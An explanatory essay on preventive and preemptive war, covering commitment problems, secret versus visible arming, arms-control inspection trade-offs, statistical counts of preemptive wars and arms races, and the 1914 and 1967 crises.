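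To avoid war, the source of power must also be divisible into small enough pieces. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which states bargain over land that brings military strength. They never fight as long as each transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. But handing over a mountain pass or a river may change the odds all at once, and if the change is large enough, the state asked to give it up will fight instead.

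Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a costly war that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Wrong forecasts and strikes that only delay

Forecasts of decline are often poor grounds for war. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France feared that Prussia was rising while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Levy suggests that at least one may have misjudged the trend. Two states can also both feel they are declining because they measure decline differently. In 1941, the United States may have feared losing its global position while Japan feared losing its regional one.

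Uncertainty about decline can favour peace if a government recognises it. Suppose the declining state in the illustration thinks that its chance of winning may fall by 0.10 or not at all. Its expected loss justifies war only if it thinks the fall is more than 60 per cent likely. Slantchev argues more generally that a declining state may accept the risk of staying at peace if it thinks its decline could be mild.

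The decision to go to war depends on the shift in power that governments expect, so the danger comes from governments that are confident and wrong. This also makes the theory hard to test. According to *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, researchers need to measure what leaders expected, not just how power actually changed.

A limited strike may also only postpone the shift. In the illustration, a shift of 0.10 takes 0.10 from the declining state in each of five later years, so a raid that delays the shift by two years saves it 0.2. The losses from the raid do not cancel out, because the state suffers them and must still accept worse terms later. If it would lose more than 0.2 from the raid and any retaliation, it should not attack. Even if it would lose less, the raid should be avoidable, since the rising state could offer it up to 0.2 more of this year's stake.

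Delaying a rival's growth can still be useful in a longer conflict. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing versions of the theory did not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one state destroys the other. One answer, in Slantchev's lecture notes, is that fighting may slow the rival's growth until each remaining step is small enough to bargain over. A strike that delays the rival may then be worthwhile if the two states use the time to reach a settlement and the attack has not made the rival determined to rebuild faster.

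## Does seeing a buildup calm a rival or alarm it?

A hundred new missiles would shift power by the same amount whether a state built them openly or in secret, but its rivals would have different choices. A rival that sees missiles under construction can protest, offer terms, arm itself or attack before they are ready, while one that sees nothing may do nothing or may attack on suspicion alone. A government may also decide not to start a programme that it expects others to notice.

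### Arming in the open and arming in secret

Theories of preventive war often treat shifts in power as given, as if they came from economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, studies shifts that a state causes by choosing to arm.

Suppose first that the rival always sees arming in time to stop it, and would rather fight than let it succeed. A state that tried to arm would be attacked before it got the weapons. The threat of preventive war therefore deters it from arming, and the rival has no reason to attack. If the rival would rather live with the new weapons than fight, the state may arm, but there is still no war.

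If the rival may miss the programme, it cannot settle on either always or never attacking without proof. If it never did, the state would be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the weapons once they were finished. If it always attacked on suspicion, the state would have no reason to start weapons it could never finish, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. As a result, the state arms some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence, including when the state is not arming.

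Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival loses 10 by striking, whether or not the target is arming, and that the strike removes any danger. If the rival waits and the target is secretly arming, the rival loses 40. Its average loss from waiting is therefore 40 times the probability that the target is arming. This equals the loss from striking at 25 per cent, so the rival does better to strike only when the probability is higher than that.

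A rival will attack only some of the time if striking and waiting look equally good, which happens when it sees a 25 per cent chance that the other state is arming. If that belief is accurate, three out of four of its attacks on suspicion hit a state that is not arming. If the rival lost only 4 by striking, the two options would look equally good at a 10 per cent chance, and nine out of ten attacks would hit a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro also find, in their own model, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on states that are not arming.

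The argument that seeing a buildup can calm a rival applies only in some cases. A government that fears an attack can cancel a missile programme, but it can't easily stop its population or industry from growing. A rival may watch that growth for decades and still face the commitment problem. Seeing a weapons programme doesn't help much either if the rival sees it too late, or if everyone knows the rival would never go to war over it.

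### What better information does

A government that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is secretly arming will attack, given the costs above. If it first gets satellite pictures that will either lower its estimate to 10 per cent or raise it to 90, it will attack only if the estimate rises. If 30 per cent was a fair estimate, the two results must average 30, so the pictures will be reassuring three times out of four. The chance of an attack therefore falls from certainty to one in four. Only one in ten of the remaining attacks would hit a state that is not arming, compared with seven in ten without the pictures.

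But if the government's first estimate is 20 per cent, it would leave its rival alone without the satellite. The satellite now gives the reassuring result seven times out of eight and the alarming one once, so it raises the chance of an attack from zero to one in eight. The government is better off with the satellite in both cases, though its rival may not see it that way. The government's average losses fall from 10 to 5.5 in the first case and from 8 to 4.75 in the second.

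So better information tends to calm a government that was already inclined to attack, but it can provoke one that was not, as with Britain in 1939. These figures leave out deterrence. Knowing about the satellite may deter a state from arming at all, but only if it finds out before the programme is under way.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by then. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

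In 2002, American intelligence agencies could not tell that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and afterwards it hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 2002, analysts thought that a government so good at concealment would leave little direct evidence, so finding nothing could hardly lower their estimate. A satellite picture that shows no weapons is reassuring only if it would have shown them had they been there.

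Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could not have "proved the negative" either. Coe and Vaynman disagree, saying that enough inspectors permanently watching every possible site would have satisfied Washington at a small fraction of the cost of war. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion and settled the matter. But the group worked under a military occupation, so it is weak evidence of what inspectors could have established while Saddam still governed.

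Saddam's own safety gave him a reason to obstruct the inspectors. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspector had to search them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and on captured recordings his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

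Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspections had not endangered Saddam. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The United States was already encouraging coups, so it may have wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

### Mobilising in order to be seen

Sometimes a government wants its rival to see its forces gathering. A state that has no intention of fighting can make a spoken threat as easily as a state that does. Scholars of crises describe two ways to make threats more believable. A state can *sink costs* by spending money it won't get back whatever happens, which a government with little at stake would be reluctant to do. Or it can *tie its hands* by making it more damaging to back down later, for instance by pledging in public to fight.

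Mobilisation does both, according to *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005). The state pays for it even if there is no war, and it improves the state's chance of winning if there is one. Take again two evenly matched states that would each lose 0.15 by fighting and so expect 0.35 from war. A state that could get 0.40 by conceding will concede. Suppose mobilising raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.65. It now expects 0.50 from war, so it will no longer settle for 0.40. What it spent on mobilising doesn't affect this choice, because the money is gone either way. Its rival now expects only 0.20 from war, down from 0.35, so the rival should prefer offering it 0.55 and keeping 0.45 to fighting.

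In his later book *Military Threats*, Slantchev argues that states can often use military moves to win concessions without raising the risk of war. But he also describes such moves as menacing even without an explicit warning, and notes that some are simply steps toward war. Mobilisation does not prove resolve either. Some states still bluff in his 2005 model, unlike in earlier models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands.

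Researchers disagree about why these displays work. Post and Sechser contrast theories that visible military action works by committing a government politically with theories that it works by shifting the balance of power. Post's earlier master's thesis, *Strength in Signals* (2014), found that spending more on a show of force made no difference to how crises ended, but that targets complied more often when the display made it harder for the government to back down. If displays work mainly through political commitment, a government could send a strong signal with a naval visit that hardly changes the odds in a war and therefore gives its rival less to fear.

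A rival should find mobilisation most alarming when it could still disrupt it and doubts that a concession would stop it.

### Capabilities that lose their value when seen

A tank still works after the enemy has photographed it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast such weapons with *clandestine capabilities*, which may stop working once the enemy knows about them. For example, a way into a computer network may depend on a software flaw that the enemy could fix in days. An owner who keeps the flaw secret cannot use it to deter anyone. But the enemy may not believe a mere claim to have a way in, and may fix the flaw if the owner demonstrates it.

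Most scholars had assumed that states would nearly always hide military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states will reveal some of them in peacetime, and are more likely to do so when they have another way to do the same job and the enemy could not easily respond. East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s, Canopy Wing, for disrupting Soviet military command. The United States had good reason to hide it, since it could have been decisive in a war and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness easily. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. It had other ways to listen and could expect the Soviet air defence forces to be slow to change their procedures.

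American policy on tracking Soviet missile submarines changed as this calculation changed. Long describes this history in International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track the submarines closely secret because it had few other sources of warning and thought the Soviet navy could adapt. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines nearer home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of this ability and discussed it openly in Congress, confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines.

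Long sees less value in revealing such secrets during a crisis, because the enemy can back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later unless the other side has secured a lasting gain by then. Jensen is more positive, suggesting in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that revealing a capability can substitute for military action or make brinkmanship less risky.

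As Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, a state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Green and Long describe a campaign that let the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real but fed it false technical details. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth, although that does not show that the deception was the reason.

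The visible part of a buildup is a poor measure of military strength. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships kept superior weapons inside the hull. A rival that counts only what it can see may overrate its chances and fight, while one that knows it is missing something may assume the worst.

### When inspection exposes weaknesses

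Coe and Vaynman explain why it is often dangerous for a state that is not arming to calm its rival by letting it inspect. An arms control agreement has to let each side see enough to catch cheating, but the more inspectors see, the more they may learn about other military secrets. The state that sent them may use this knowledge to attack or to win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

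Suppose that a state would gain 20 by arming undetected and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. It would do better not to cheat if the inspectors had more than a 40 per cent chance of catching it. But suppose that any inspection with more than a 30 per cent chance of success would also reveal enough about the state's air defences to make attacking it worthwhile. Then no level of inspection could deter cheating without also making an attack worthwhile. If a less intrusive method raised the 30 per cent limit to 50 per cent, any level between 40 and 50 per cent would meet both conditions.

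In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if inspectors missed some violations. On this view, distrust alone cannot explain why arms control fails, because inspection can substitute for trust. But the inspected state also has to believe that its rival will not exploit what it learns.

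The arms talks between the world wars fit this argument well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The great powers limited them by treaty without inspections. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell what it was doing. Inspectors had monitored Germany successfully after 1918, but Britain would not admit them to its own depots. It feared that inspectors would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

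During the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers count missiles in fixed silos without inspectors, which helped make the SALT I agreement possible. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise that they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles relied on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

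The sensor is good evidence for the theory, but the Soviet change of mind is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman say Soviet political leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. They did so under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who may have wanted an agreement for other reasons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible.

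A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. But both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had little reason to trust inspectors after the CIA infiltrated their teams.

### Capability and intention

A rival may see a capability clearly and still not know what it is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. A satellite picture of a data centre, for example, shows the building more clearly than what it is used for. A government can also be sure that a rival is hostile without knowing what weapons the rival has, as Washington was with Saddam Hussein.

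The table gives the expected pressure to strike first in each case, assuming a strike would do serious and lasting damage. "Clear" means clearly hostile, because a rival convinced of a state's peaceful intentions has little reason to attack it. The ratings are inferences from the theory, not measurements.

| Capability | Intentions | Pressure for a preemptive strike | Pressure for a preventive strike |
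|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Clear | High if an attack looks imminent and striking first would blunt it; otherwise low | Low if the threat of attack can stop the programme; higher if the shift comes from growth that a government can't call off |
| Visible | Unclear | Moderate in a crisis, when defensive and offensive preparations look alike | Moderate, rising as the time left to act runs out |
| Hidden | Clear | Moderate, because the rival expects an attack but can't see when it will come, so false alarms are more dangerous | High, and the strike may hit a state that is not arming |
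| Hidden | Unclear | Low, because the rival sees nothing to react to, though it may be taken by surprise | Low until the rival becomes suspicious, after which it is hard to reassure |

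## How often have buildups ended in a first strike?

States have rarely started wars because they thought they were about to be attacked. They seem to have started them more often because they feared that power would later shift against them, although estimates of how often vary widely. Most disputes that follow an arms race do not become wars, but in most studies they become wars two or three times as often as other disputes.

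These findings come from two kinds of research. Some scholars take a list of wars and ask why each one started, while others take a list of disputes and ask whether war was more likely when both sides had been arming.

### Three preemptive wars

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* that such wars are very rare. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, he counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. The First World War may not belong on the list, because it was at least partly preventive if Levy is right that German leaders wanted a war in 1914 to block Russia's rise.

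The Carnegie Council essay attributes the rarity of first strikes after buildups to uncertainty, since hostile states can seldom be sure whether the other's mobilisation is aggressive or defensive. A government may be worried enough to call up its own reserves but not sure enough to start a war, so this explanation is compatible with the security dilemma, in which the same uncertainty makes states more afraid. In Schelling's model, too, a government should wait unless the chance of being attacked is above a certain threshold.

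Starting a war also damages a country politically. RAND notes that the damage is greatest when other countries do not see the threat as dire, and that it can outweigh even a considerable military advantage. Its example is Israel's decision not to preempt Egypt in October 1973. Some governments may also have moral objections. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a strong aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945, although that attack would have been preventive rather than preemptive.

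Reiter (2025) argues more broadly in *Untied Hands* that leaders can keep conflicts limited. He points out that in the 2025 fighting, Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defences but did not attack American warships in the Persian Gulf. The United States also limited its attacks on Iran. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, concludes from the book that leaders tend to be careful and avoid risky tactics.

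Reiter concludes that "when all sides want to secure peace, they can". This is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on cases in which one side does not want peace. The restraint Reiter describes kept one round of fighting with Iran short, but it did not prevent another first strike by Israel and the United States eight months later, in February 2026.

### Lindley's count of 79 wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrived at a much higher figure. He used a standard list of 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. He used a second database to identify *revisionist* states, which wanted to overturn the status quo, and assumed that all the others were content with it.

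He reasoned that a contented state would attack a revisionist one only if it felt threatened. When a revisionist state attacked a contented one, he attributed the war to ambition.

| Who attacked whom | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|
| A status quo state attacked a revisionist one | 15 | Yes |
| A status quo state attacked another | 2 | Probably |
| A revisionist state attacked another | 9 | Possibly |
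| A revisionist state attacked a status quo one | 53 | No |

The first row covers 19 per cent of all the wars, and the first three rows together cover 26 wars, or 33 per cent.

Lindley reached his best estimate, 29 per cent, by comparing the attackers' strength, measured by an index of population, industry and armed forces. In the 15 wars in the first row, the attacker had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined strength. Attackers in the last row had 70 per cent. Lindley took this as a sign that his classification was right, since a state that feels forced to fight can't wait until it is stronger. When he added the 11 doubtful wars to the 15, the attackers' average share rose only to 48 per cent. That is about what he would expect if eight of the 11 resembled the first group and three resembled the last, which would bring the first group to 23 wars, or 29 per cent.

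This last step is unreliable, because many mixtures of strong and weak attackers would give the same average. It also fits preemption better than prevention. A state that fears imminent attack may have to fight from weakness, but Levy finds that weaker states rarely fight preventively. So the weakness of Lindley's attackers is doubtful evidence that they were trying to stop a rival's rise.

The classification also puts the Vietnam War in the first row, because the databases list the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as revisionist. Lindley concedes that many analysts would hesitate to call that war preemptive or preventive. He left it there, arguing that he should not alter well-established databases and that errors in opposite directions would probably offset each other, but he doesn't show that they do. His rule also counts only ambition when a revisionist state attacks, though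 such a state may attack partly because it fears decline.

### Why the two counts differ

Lindley's databases do not record how soon an attacker expected to be attacked, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. Reiter's three preemptive wars would make up only about 4 per cent of Lindley's 79. If all three are among the 23 that Lindley counts, the other 20 must be preventive or wrongly classified. Combining prevention with preemption could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the two counts, but Lindley's method cannot show how many of the 20 were preventive.

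The comparison is rough because Reiter's three wars come from a single century and China joined a war that had already begun. Writers such as Taylor and Gray, who look for preventive motives in individual wars, find far more of them than Lindley does. Such motives may have been present in most wars but decisive in only a few.

Lindley also found that the share of wars that were preemptive or preventive rose from 15–18 per cent up to 1900 to 30–39 per cent after 1945. But the share had been falling since about 1970, and he advises against making too much of trends in such small numbers.

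Lindley's figures amount to between 15 and 23 preemptive or preventive wars in 180 years, or one every eight to twelve years. This rate measures how often states attack out of fear, which a share of all wars does not. Over roughly the same period, states threatened, displayed or used force against one another in about 2,300 disputes. If each of the 23 wars grew out of one dispute, about one dispute in a hundred led to such a war.

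### Arms races and war

Reiter's and Lindley's counts both leave out the buildups that ended peacefully, so neither shows how often a buildup leads to war. Studies of arms races come closer to answering that question.

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace examined 99 disputes. He estimated how fast each side had been expanding its military beforehand and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both were expanding quickly. By this measure, 28 of the disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might well help to cause it.

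Other researchers could not reproduce Wallace's measure, and pointed out that multiplying two states' rates of expansion could make a one-sided buildup look like a race. If one state expands by 18 per cent and the other by 2, the product is 36, the same as if each had expanded by 6 per cent. They also objected to how he counted the world wars, which supplied most of his evidence. He split each war into pairs of opponents, so a war of three states against two would count as six. He even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had already lasted years.

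When critics counted the disputes again using different rules, most of the difference disappeared. In one version, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of the other 73. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. One more war among those 13 disputes would have raised the rate from 23 to 31 per cent.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by running the test with measures that two of the critics, Diehl and Horn, had proposed. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars after an arms race, whichever measure and list of disputes she used. Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. With Diehl's measure and the longest list, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with about six expected if there were no link.

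Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning states that see each other as threatening competitors, give a result similar to Sample's. Confrontations that killed at least a thousand people count as wars in these data. The measure of buildups is still provisional, so the agreement is encouraging but does not confirm Sample's result.

| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
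|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Recount by critics | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

All of these counts except Wallace's suggest that about a quarter or a fifth of disputes that follow an arms race become wars. They also show that wars can start without an arms race. In the newer data, 180 of the 200 wars began without a mutual buildup.

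None of the counts shows who attacked first or why. The state that attacked may have feared its rival's new weapons, or it may have built up its own forces for conquest. If Lindley's 29 per cent also holds for wars that follow arms races, then about 6 per cent of disputes after a mutual buildup in the newer data led to a preemptive or preventive war. The true share could be higher, since an arms race gives both sides something to fear.

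Arms-race studies are also a poor test of the theory of preventive war. If two rivals arm at the same rate, their relative strength may hardly change, and neither has to fear decline. The commitment problem is worse when one side pulls ahead, but measures of mutual buildup exclude such cases by design.

### Why arming and war may go together

States that expect a war have good reason to arm for it, so the expectation of war, and the dispute behind it, could explain both the arms race and the fighting. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly or not at all.

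Even if arming has no effect on the chance of war, states that arm can go to war much more often than states that do not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 pairs of states have a bitter quarrel and a 25 per cent chance of war, whether they arm or not. Another 400 pairs are on better terms and have a 5 per cent chance. Eighty of the bitter pairs and 20 of the others arm. Of the 100 pairs that arm, 21 can be expected to go to war (20 bitter pairs and one other). Of the 400 that do not arm, 24 can be expected to, or 6 per cent. A researcher who could not tell which quarrels were bitter would find that war was more than three times as likely after an arms race.

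Studies that look only at disputes can also miss the benefits of arming. If a state arms and its rival decides not to challenge it, there is no dispute to count. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals would have 40 disputes and 4 wars if they did not arm. If they armed, they would have only 10 disputes, of which 2 would become wars. Arming would have halved the number of wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would see the share that became wars double from 10 to 20 per cent.

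Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tried to correct this by identifying conventional arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. The racing pairs were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, although they should have had fewer disputes if arming deterred challenges. Because hostility could have caused both the arming and the fighting, Gibler and colleagues also modelled the start of disputes separately from their growth into wars, and still found no sign that arms races deterred anyone.

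This is the best evidence among these studies that arms races do not usually keep the peace. It is weaker evidence that they cause war, because two governments may know things about their quarrel that no database records, including a private decision to fight once their forces are ready. The result also concerns conventional weapons, so it does not show that nuclear forces fail to deter.

### Crises and raids that the lists leave out

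Reiter's low count suggests that preemption is rare among wars, but it does not measure how often mobilisation leads to preemption. Measuring that would also require counting the crises in which a government saw its rival mobilise and waited. Including those crises would make preemption look rarer still. If states had mobilised against each other 100 times in the period Reiter studied, even counting all three of his preemptive wars would give a rate of only 3 per cent.

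Lists of wars also leave out small attacks, which makes preventive strikes look rarer than they are. Israel's raid on Osirak, for example, killed far fewer than a thousand people, so it would not count as a war in Lindley's data, and a raid on a single data centre probably wouldn't either. These lists are most likely to omit attackers who thought they could destroy what they feared without starting a war.

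## What did governments do when they saw a rival's forces build up?

Some governments attacked first when they saw a rival's forces build up, and others waited. Israel attacked Egypt in June 1967 after watching Egyptian troops arrive in Sinai for three weeks. In October 1973 it had much better evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but it let them strike first.

### July 1914

On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum over the murder of the Austro-Hungarian heir. Russia decided to protect Serbia, partly to keep its influence in the Balkans. According to Meduza's *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), the Russian government spent 26 to 29 July considering a partial mobilisation to put pressure on Vienna. Military leaders then persuaded Tsar Nicholas II that anything less than full mobilisation would leave Russia vulnerable, especially if Germany joined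 the war. He ordered full mobilisation on 30 July.

Russia began secret preparations on 25 July so that it could later mobilise faster. Reports of the preparations reached Berlin early the next morning, and by the afternoon of 27 July German intelligence was sure of what they meant.

These reports alarmed German generals because their war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. They intended to leave the eastern border lightly defended, send most of the army through Belgium to defeat France, and then turn east. Each day of Russian preparation left them less time to beat France. They also needed to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare its defences. The plan therefore required Germany to attack almost as soon as it mobilised.

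Germany could mobilise, press Austria-Hungary to settle, or wait and risk having to divide its army between two fronts. At 3 a.m. on 30 July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilisation 15 hours later. Berlin had reliable confirmation of the order shortly before noon on 31 July and began its own preliminary mobilisation about an hour later. It declared war on Russia the next day and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

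### Did mobilisation cause the war in 1914?

*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that Europe's leaders greatly overrated the power of attack. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence, but many generals thought they favoured the attacker. The French general Foch reasoned that if 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and each man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fired ten times as fast, the margin would be 10,000. Foch ignored how much harder it is to hit men in trenches than men crossing open ground.

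Van Evera argues that the gain from mobilising first depends on how long a state can keep its preparations secret, how much its head start changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory it can then take or hold. If any of these is zero, the state has no reason to mobilise first. In July 1914, governments detected signs of most of their rivals' secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to decide how to respond. Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by moving first.

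Many leaders thought a few days' delay would matter. General Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke, the German chief of staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

Some leaders also overestimated how well they could hide their preparations. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and Russian commanders were determined not to be surprised again. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently thought that Russia too could mobilise without Germany finding out at once, but the German ambassador then came to his ministry with one of the red posters announcing the mobilisation.

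Van Evera concludes that the First World War was "in some modest measure preemptive", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. He has to infer motives largely from what leaders said about speed and secrecy, and they did not all agree. Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first.

Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues disagree in *New Light on 1914?* (2017) about how much the mobilisations mattered. The historian Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's early measures put real pressure on Germany. He argues that Russian leaders must have known these measures were dangerous, since they would not otherwise have needed to hide them.

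Trachtenberg doubts the popular story that military timetables dragged statesmen into war just as they were about to reach an agreement. No government had given much thought to terms that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and leave Serbia independent. Leaders became interested in a settlement only because military preparations had made war a real possibility. Bethmann, for example, changed course after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation. Trachtenberg grants that Russia's general mobilisation then cut diplomacy short, but there might have been little diplomacy without the earlier measures.

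On the night of 29 July, Berlin also received Britain's warning that it would probably join a continental war. This may have influenced Bethmann as much as the Russian mobilisation did, so the timing of his change of heart is weaker evidence for this argument.

Trachtenberg also suggests that mobilisation can provoke a preventive war by revealing how hostile a rival is. Even a buildup that lasts only weeks can strengthen a government's fears about the next ten years, because the government may conclude that a rival this hostile now will be impossible to live with once it is stronger.

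The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that arguing over who mobilised first is a distraction. He believes Germany preferred a continental war to a local defeat of Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. On his reading, France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days. Another critic, Stephen Schuker, objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds German fears reasonable. Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years, although this plan is evidence only of what Russia would be able to do.

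Moltke's private views also fit a preventive motive for war better than a belief in quick victory. In 1905 he predicted that a war against France alone would be long and exhausting, and in later studies his staff doubted that Germany could surround and destroy the French army. A commander who expects a long war has less reason to think that a two-day lead will decide it, but he may still want to fight before the odds get worse. Moltke seems to have worried both about losing a few days and about Germany's odds worsening over the years.

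Most of these governments tried to make the other side look like the aggressor. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Germans would unite behind the war and Britain might stay out. France delayed full mobilisation until Germany had issued ultimatums to both Russia and France. But Germany's plan required it to invade neutral Belgium, and Britain declared war on the day the invasion began.

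### Israel in 1967

In mid-May 1967 Egypt openly sent troops into the Sinai desert. The Soviet Union had wrongly told President Nasser that Israel was massing forces against Syria, Egypt's ally, and he wanted to show that he would defend it. He then told the United Nations peacekeepers on the border to leave. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war.

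Israeli intelligence at first took Egypt's troop movements for a show of force. Egypt had made a similar move in 1960 without attacking, and part of its army was fighting in Yemen. Israeli leaders became much more worried when the peacekeepers left and Nasser closed the straits. On 30 May, Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt, which raised the prospect of war on another front.

After Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping in May 1967, Israel could accept the closure, wait for the United States to organise an international convoy through the straits, or attack. Its generals wanted to attack soon, arguing that the Egyptians were digging in and might bomb Israeli airfields first. Israel also could not stay mobilised for long, because most of its soldiers were reservists and the economy was stalling without them. Egypt had a larger standing army and could keep troops in Sinai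 at much less cost to its economy.

The cabinet split evenly over whether to attack, then agreed on 28 May to give diplomacy more time. President Johnson had asked for the delay and warned that Israel would be alone only if it decided to go alone. But the convoy attracted few volunteers, and the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington with the impression that the Americans would not object strongly to an attack. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June. The next morning Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields, and by the end of the day Egypt had lost about 300 aircraft, most of them on the ground.

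It is doubtful that Egypt was about to invade Israel when Israel attacked it in June 1967, although RAND calls this the archetypal preemptive attack. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. He thought the two divisions that Egypt sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

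Historians drawing on Egyptian accounts say that Field Marshal Amer, the head of the armed forces, planned to bomb Israel around 27 May. Nasser called off the attack after warnings from Washington and Moscow. On 2 June he reportedly told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days and to let Israel strike first, because he did not want to be blamed for starting the war. His air force commander warned that the first strike might be crippling.

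*Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that a state that heads off a threat may also destroy the evidence that the threat was real. If Nasser had attacked in July 1967, few people would now doubt Israel's reasons. He probably did not intend to attack first in early June, but Israel could not be sure that he wouldn't change his mind or lose control of Amer, his military commander. Besides fearing an imminent attack, Israeli leaders wanted to reopen the Straits of Tiran and show that they would carry out their threats.

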